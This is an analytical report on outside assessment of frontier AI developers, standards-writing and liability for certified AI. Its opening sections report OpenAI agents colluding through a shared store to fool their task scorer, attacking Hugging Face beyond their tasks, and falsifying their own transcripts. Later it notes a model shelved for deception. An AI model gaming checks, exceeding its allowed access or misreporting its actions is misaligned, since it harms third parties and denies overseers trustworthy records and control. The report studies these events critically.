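OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another through a shared software store, and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many worked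 together to fool the program that scored their tasks, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first after they asked how it had put together the data and then after they pointed out gaps in the data. They didn't learn until the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. If they had left after two days, they would have misunderstood an important part of the incident.

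The three assessors received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that an agent had falsified so that it appeared to have run a different command. The falsification was small in scale, but it complicates checking a developer's claims against its records, a method that worked in theory for PIP's implants, because an auditor of AI agents also has to know that the agents could not edit those records.

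OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. The investigators could explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but their task did not include judging why nobody had stopped it or whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. An auditor of safety management would have started with those two questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser.

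METR took no fee for the investigation, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and its comments on emphasis and tone led to some edits. Wijk and colleagues found no important redactions beyond those they noted in the text. They admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

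A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. This overstates the standards of other industries, where clients usually pay their certifiers. The reader's stronger point was that OpenAI could refuse access next time or stop the free credits. Credits are a weaker inducement than a fee because METR cannot pay salaries with them, but METR might not be able to afford the same work without them. A central fund like Gujarat's could remove that dependence by buying the credits, but it could not buy the transcripts, so the developer would still decide whether an investigation took place.

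### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside the company. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to offer this service, but its point is sound. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a certificate for OpenAI's products would not have covered it.

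In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking at whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether it would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.
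- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

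Transluce's access falls short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

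If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A tip-off exposed PIP's fraud, and few people would give one if their employer had to hear about it first. An assessor at OpenAI would need a separate, confidential channel for such warnings.

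| Assessment | People and time | Evidence | What the developer could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, Anthropic | Three authors | Internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| METR's research-speed assessment, Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
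| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Non-public information |
| Apollo's pilot, OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff |
| Transluce's pilot, OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

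OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce may say whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will send its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but under the agreement Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. If it found a serious fault in a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it would report the fault to the committee but could not tell the public.

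### A release that OpenAI stopped by itself

OpenAI has also held back a model without certification requiring it to. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

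This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a release, which is one of the conditions for meaningful safety management. Stopping this one presumably cost the company money. However, the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

The standard was also OpenAI's own. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much better it did on the tests its predecessor failed. A certifier could help by recording the pass mark before the test and confirming afterwards that the company had not lowered it.

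### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, did not sign. The signatories committed to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent board committee review compliance.

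The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the ones that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for the technical controls |
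| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has written the standards for its controls. Those standards are internal, so each company will again decide for itself whether its controls are sufficient. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

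The accord does not define a qualified auditor either. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, has criticised this omission. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from a definition that favoured established audit firms, but her criticism is fair. Without a definition, a company could hire a team of AI researchers, an accountancy firm or a friendly consultant and claim to have kept its promise. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. Frontier developers are planning a standards authority, and bills before Congress would make outside assessment compulsory, but the auditors hired this December will have no guidance from either.

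Even a well-qualified auditor would have trouble deciding what to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such standards. Anthropic's redactions show that this will be hard, because the most informative evidence may also be the most useful to competitors.

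### The price of a serious look

The work costs a lot compared with an ordinary audit, but not much for a frontier developer. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, their pilot will take two person-years. Doing the same once a year at all six signatories would take 12 full-time people. They would assess only whether models undermine their developer's control. The EU Code also makes it compulsory to assess the risks of weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, which would need other specialists.

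Finding the specialists may be harder than paying them. METR has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It charges no fees for these assessments, but because there are so few developers to assess, it has much to lose if one stops inviting it.

None of this can yet show that outside assessment makes AI safer. The developers volunteered, so they may differ from those that would refuse, and some of the assessments have only just begun. Anthropic and OpenAI were also changing their own safety work after the summer's incidents, so if their agents cause less trouble in 2027, the reason could be the assessors, the companies' own changes or chance. The accord makes comparison harder still, because all six signatories are due to hire auditors by the same day, which leaves few frontier developers without an auditor to compare them with. Researchers could more easily follow up single findings, for instance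 by checking in a year whether Anthropic has strengthened the monitoring that METR doubted. Stronger monitoring would at least show that the company had acted on an outside criticism.

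## Who writes the standards

METR had to judge Anthropic against Anthropic's own limits, and the companies that signed the White House accord will write the standards for their own controls. A common standard would stop individual developers from choosing their own rules. But developers also send people to the committees that write common standards, which creates a risk of standards capture, where the firms that a standard binds shape it to their own advantage and against its public purpose. Industry influence can also be useful. For example, an engineer who gets a committee to replace an unworkable test with a better one helps both their employer and the public.

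### Four routes of influence

The simplest route into standards-writing is to pay for staff time. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and participants mostly rely on their employers to cover the cost. The EU subsidises four organisations to represent other interests. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, their average yearly grants for all standards work, not only AI, are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). If an expert costs €120,000 a year, the ETUC grant pays for three people to follow every European standard that affects workers, while a large technology company can assign that many to AI alone.

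Firms also hold much of the technical knowledge. If a developer's engineer tells a committee that a test would take months or give meaningless results, the other members may have no way to check. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, 13 named advocacy, ten named academic capture, and nine named information management. The experts gave informed opinions about policy in general rather than observations of a standards committee, but their answers suggest that firms have the most influence before anyone votes.

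The third route is for a firm to keep a requirement but weaken its wording, for example by changing "shall" to "should", or by replacing a limit with a duty to define and document one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described the European committee's work on AI as "procedure- and documentation-oriented" and proposed a benchmarking institute to supply more substantive standards. But process-only wording can also arise without company pressure. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish its risk management standard sooner. This probably made the standard less specific.

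Finally, large firms can support requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. A fixed compliance cost of $1 million is 10% of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million a year and 0.01% for a developer that earns $10 billion. The large developer might welcome an expensive rule that did little for safety. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about other outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Vague wording would also weaken this advantage, since a requirement that any developer can meet on paper will not keep many rivals out.

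### How the European committee works

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Companies do not join it directly. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint the experts, and a multinational can seek places through its offices in several countries. A standard then goes through these stages:

1. Experts in one of five working groups write the draft and argue over it until they reach consensus, which means that nobody important to the subject still firmly opposes a major point. It does not require unanimity.
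2. Commission officials check whether the draft fits the law.
3. In the public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments from anyone in their country and vote on the draft.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

Under a 2022 change to EU law, only national bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area can make decisions on standards requested by the Commission. Companies have no vote, so their best opportunity to influence a standard is in the first stage. By the enquiry, a national body has to accept or reject a long document as a whole, and it is unlikely to reject it over one weak clause.

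The Commission had seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21 when it replied to the Ombudsman. They advise on the law but do not draft or vote. A representative of Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. This group's discussions matter most for certification, so having a small firms' representative as chair gives some protection against rules that only large companies can afford.

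### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the committee's members for *Bias baked in* (2025). According to Euronews (2025), it found that 54 of 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, so together they had about as many members as all of civil society.

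The count has weaknesses. The committee's list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so the campaigners had to work out affiliations themselves. Company staff may be easier to identify because some advertise their role, as an Oracle executive quoted in the report did on LinkedIn. The committee also has more than 143 members. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, mentions hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Finally, the count does not show who attended, who wrote the text or whose proposals succeeded.

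The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This result and the campaigners' 55% could both be right, because the 55% includes consultancies. Without them, companies made up 54 of the 143 members, or 38%. If the consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the other 62% would match the Commission's claim.

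So the disagreement may be about how to count consultants. A consultant could be working for a children's charity or for Google, and the public cannot find out which, because members need not publish their clients. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use unminuted information from a meeting also must not reveal who else took part or for whom.

Trade unions have a larger role than you would expect from their numbers. An ETUC representative has led the task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023, and unions take part in several working groups. ETUC describes a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 with about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Consumers, unions and small businesses had representatives there, as did the equality network Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, attended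 as part of a national delegation.

The ETUC newsletter also suggests that the groups writing the standards have too few people for the work. The group writing the standard on datasets was asking for more contributions, and the editors of the risk management standard had over 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. When volunteers are scarce, people whose employers pay them to attend gain influence without having to outvote anyone. Members of the task group review the newsletter before publication, so it is unlikely to contain open complaints. The Commission itself says that the subsidised organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, weak participation at national level, and a lack of skills in standards work.

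### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write such law in closed meetings. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes, name its experts' employers, and follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

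The Commission replied that a draft is not yet law, so the Court's reasoning does not extend to drafts or minutes, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, arguing that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise. This is a fair argument against excluding firms, but it does not justify keeping their names secret, since a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and still disclose who employs them.

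The Commission's description of its checks was better supported. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act, because its concept of risk and its aim differ from the Act's. Companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved money if the Commission had accepted it.

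In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Court had not settled whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). But she urged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open. Her office investigates EU institutions, so the decision largely clears the Commission's supervision. She did not rule on whether companies had too much influence inside the committee.

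### Missed deadlines and six late drafts

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, and the committee missed the August 2025 deadline. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the effort of reaching consensus in such a diverse committee, and requests for standards in areas with no established methods. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

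Commercial interests can slow a committee down even if nobody stalls on purpose. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus and whose work slowed between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe compared proposed standards with the organisation's non-binding documents and linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain, which had grown as the internet became commercial. JTC 21 has similar conflicts and higher legal stakes. But Simcoe's committees were choosing compatible technology, while JTC 21 also has to deal with fundamental rights, so part of its delay may be honest disagreement about values.

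Companies can also benefit from delaying a standard. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk AI should apply only once standards and other support were ready. This would have given a company that wanted the rules to apply later a reason to prolong the committee's discussions. The EU has since postponed those rules. Delays to standards may hurt smaller firms, because showing compliance without a standard is more complex and expensive. Smith gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for a costly assessment by a notified body until the EU harmonised a standard in 2025.

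In October 2025, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

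Smith reports heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation and governance, and sees a tension between speed and consensus. The rule on comments is the easiest part to criticise. If a trade union notices during the enquiry that a draft lets an employer ignore a serious risk to staff, the committee can still publish the standard with that gap after a positive vote, and companies can rely on the presumption of conformity until a second version appears. Choosing "already-active" experts also favours organisations that could afford to be active from the start.

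CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the subsidised organisations, that the measure is exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. National bodies can still vote down a bad draft. Not taking the measure also had a drawback, since the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026 with no standards to support them.

The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The plan presented in Copenhagen shows how unevenly the work had advanced:

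| Subject | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft due in mid-December |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned from 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned from 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Experts rewriting the draft after objections from the Commission |
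| Datasets; bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |

Only EN 18286 is known to have got through since then; the risk management standard was still out for comment in May.

Frontier developers face a much longer wait for standards of their own, because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. EN 18286 took three years and five months from the Commission's first request to its citation in October 2026. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models today and the work took as long, the first would be cited in about May 2030. A developer that releases a new model every six months would have released about seven more by then.

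### What changed in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills that gap for now. Its drafting is easier to follow because the Commission published each version. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

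Every version included the four risks that the final Code makes compulsory. The rest of the compulsory list shrank:

| Version | Other compulsory risks |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination; use of models to automate AI research |
| December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
| March 2025 | None; discrimination moved to an optional list |
| July 2025 (final) | None, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks |

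Industry wanted narrower duties and got them on this point. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested against the March draft, and the final text partly met their objection. There was also a reasonable argument for narrowing the duties, because the Act ties systemic risk to what the most capable models can do, while a recruitment tool can discriminate on a large scale with a very simple model.

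Industry mostly lost the argument over outside evaluation. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to compulsory outside assessment of these models, saying that legislators had deliberately left it out of the Act. The March draft required it anyway, with exceptions, and so does the final Code. Meta then refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that the Code was not written entirely to suit the largest companies.

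A comparison of drafts can show which requests succeeded, but not why. The chairs may have narrowed the list because developers pressed them, because other experts persuaded them, or because they feared that nobody would sign a voluntary code that was too strict. That fear would give large developers influence even if they never attended a meeting, since a voluntary code for frontier models is of little use unless the few companies that build them sign it.

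### A standards authority run by developers

In the United States, AI companies may soon write the standards themselves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the country create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

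The companies are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. But brokers who deal with the public are legally required to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The companies plan to launch their authority without government oversight, and have not said what enforcement powers it will have. Without compulsory membership, a developer that disliked a standard could leave.

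According to Stan, the developers first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This is evidence that they did not design the authority to keep the government out. The result is still no safer, because the public would depend on the companies' good intentions whatever the reason for the design.

Funding is a further problem. Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry, so that the authority could attract skilled staff and pay for computing power. If the three founders shared the cost equally, any one could remove a third of the budget by leaving. A levy the companies could not withdraw would protect the authority better. The power to certify auditors also needs protection from developers, who could otherwise influence both the test and the choice of who is qualified to run it.

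Not all AI developers support the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Cohere's objection fits the theory that standards shut out small rivals, but Meta is one of the richest companies, so it must have had other reasons. Large firms do not all want the same rules, and rivals who write standards together may expose one another's self-serving proposals, though they are less likely to do so when a weak rule suits all of them.

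### Telling influence from capture

Companies have a good case for being on these committees. Their engineers know which tests work, and a standard written without them might require measurements that nobody can make. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards. The committees also decide by consensus, so a proposal has to survive objections from competitors, unions and national delegations. This limits what one firm can achieve, and the number of Microsoft employees on a committee is therefore weak evidence of the company's influence.

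However, consensus protects the public less well than it seems to. It stops a company from imposing its own text, but it can also help the company block someone else's. A firm that wants a strict limit removed only has to keep objecting until the others accept softer wording so that they can finish.

Direct proof of improper influence occasionally emerges. In 2007 the Swedish standards institute voted on whether to support a Microsoft document format as an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined shortly before the vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for taking part. The institute annulled the result, formally because one participant had voted more than once. No comparable evidence has emerged about JTC 21.

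Without such an admission, researchers would have to trace how individual clauses were drafted. The case for capture would be strong if a company had asked for a specific change that weakened protection, and the committee had accepted it without a technical justification despite well-founded objections from others. A pattern across many clauses would be more convincing than one example. If the committee had regularly adopted costly requirements over the objections of large firms, that would count against capture.

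Researchers would also have to separate important comments from trivial ones, because overall acceptance rates can wrongly suggest favouritism. Suppose a committee accepts 120 of 200 comments from companies, or 60%, and 20 of 50 from civil society, or 40%. If 150 of the company comments only correct definitions and cross-references, and the committee accepts 110 of those, it has accepted 10 of the companies' 50 comments on substance, or 20%. If all the civil society comments are on substance, their acceptance rate is twice as high.

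Nobody outside the committee can do this calculation for JTC 21, because its working documents are confidential. Comments in the public enquiry also reach the committee through the national bodies, so even the committee's records may not show which company first suggested a change. The evidence so far shows that large firms have the means and opportunity to shape the standards, and that some texts have changed in their favour, but not that the firms' influence caused those changes. The Commission already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how well different groups are represented. It could also ask them to report who proposed each substantive change the committee accepted, and why the committee agreed to it.

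## Liability and insurance for certified systems

The wording of a standard matters when a court decides whether a company that followed it must still pay for an accident. Suppose a certified AI agent changes the doses on a hospital's drug charts and a patient dies. If the certificate is a full defence, the family's claim against the developer fails. If it is evidence of care, the court weighs it with the other evidence. The court may also treat the certificate as irrelevant and consider only whether the agent was defective.

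### What compliance proves in American courts

American law has examples of all three rules. The best-known full defence protects makers of medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, which took the agency an average of about 1,200 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had refused this protection to a device cleared through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and mostly checked that a new device resembled an old one. A public agency had therefore examined the safety of the particular product before its maker got the defence, and a private certificate for a developer's management system offers much less than that.

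Pennsylvania is at the other extreme. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to bar a scaffold maker from telling the jury that its product met industry and government standards. The injured man had sued under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was, so evidence of its care was irrelevant.

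Most American courts take the middle position. Its classic source is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required." An AI developer that follows the same standard as all its competitors could also be held liable if a cheap, available safeguard would have prevented the harm.

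Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a product that breaks a safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Obeying the rule counts in the maker's favour, but a court may still find a defect. Breaking a standard can therefore hurt a company more than following it helps. Section 4 covers only government rules, and a private committee's standard usually carries less weight. Some states are more generous to manufacturers. Texas, for example, presumes that a maker is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard, although the claimant can argue that the standard was inadequate.

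### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so if a start-up's triage tool is faulty because of a defect in the model inside it, the model's developer could also be liable.

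A certificate is not a defence under the directive, but it may affect the proof. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A provider that followed a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 can respond that it is presumed to have met the matching rules of the AI Act. The claimant can still win by showing that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A manufacturer escapes liability if legal requirements caused the defect, but this exception is unlikely to help a company that chose to follow a voluntary standard.

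Courts can also help claimants by ordering the developer to disclose evidence that only the developer holds, and they presume a defect if the developer refuses. This could lead a developer with a poor record to prefer a superficial audit, because a thorough report describing a fault that the developer then ignored would be very damaging in court.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not a company's lost business. If an AI agent shut down a factory without hurting anyone, the factory's owner would have to rely on national law or its contract with the supplier, and the supplier may have limited its liability.

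### How California dropped a full defence

On 26 March 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney amended his bill SB 813 to protect developers of certified AI from all claims for injury or property damage except those for intentional misconduct. The Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and the protection would apply if the certification was in force when the injury occurred (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft*, 2025). According to the bill's findings, reducing litigation risk would encourage investment and also promote "heightened care".

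The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) casts doubt on the second claim. In its example, a fleet operator buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the operator nor the developer. It adds that operators would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified software, because anything they found might later count as proof of intent.

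A developer's incentive to go beyond the standard would suffer too. Suppose a certified model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and the developer would normally have to pay for all of it. A safeguard that the standard does not require would cost $5 million a year and halve the risk. It would therefore prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, but how much of that the developer saves depends on what the certificate does in court:

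| Effect of the certificate | Developer's expected saving | Worth $5 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | $10 million | Yes |
| Evidence that defeats 40% of claims | $6 million | Yes |
| Evidence that defeats 60% of claims | $4 million | No |
| Full defence | Nothing | No |

Even a certificate that counts only as evidence can weaken a developer's incentive to add safeguards if courts give it too much weight. Courts can avoid this by asking whether the developer left out an obvious extra safeguard, as Judge Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radio receivers.

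The best argument for a full defence is that it might attract careless developers who would otherwise ignore the standard. But the defence saves a developer only what it would otherwise expect to pay in liability. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the developer in the example would expect to pay $2 million a year, and would not spend $3 million a year on certification to avoid it. Where victims can easily prove their case, the defence is attractive to developers, but it removes liability that was already giving them a reason to take care.

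The bill's opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies. The attorneys argued that developers could already use compliance with a good standard to show reasonable care, and that victims should not lose their rights when a standard was bad. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, was also in an awkward position because, as it told the committee, it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify as certifiers.

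McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and then removed it altogether:

| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the certifiers or verifiers | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| 5 January 2026 | A new state AI standards commission | No special effect |
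| Amendments proposed on 1 July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that even the presumption could make trials more complex. By January 2026, Fathom was defending the bill on other grounds, arguing that the proposed verifiers could adapt faster than regulators and comparing them to the private body that writes American accounting standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

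By the summer, the plan was for a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The lower tier would test whether an AI system met California law, and the upper tier would test whether it was substantially safer than the law required. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, favoured a standing body because technical rules written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

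Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and both tiers of standards, and made it explicit that no company has to hire a verifier. The August amendments had defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether an AI system meets minimum legal requirements for safety and security. Before the final vote on 30 August, legislators changed the definition to cover the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This moved the audit from examining the product towards examining its management, a weakness it shares with many existing certificates.

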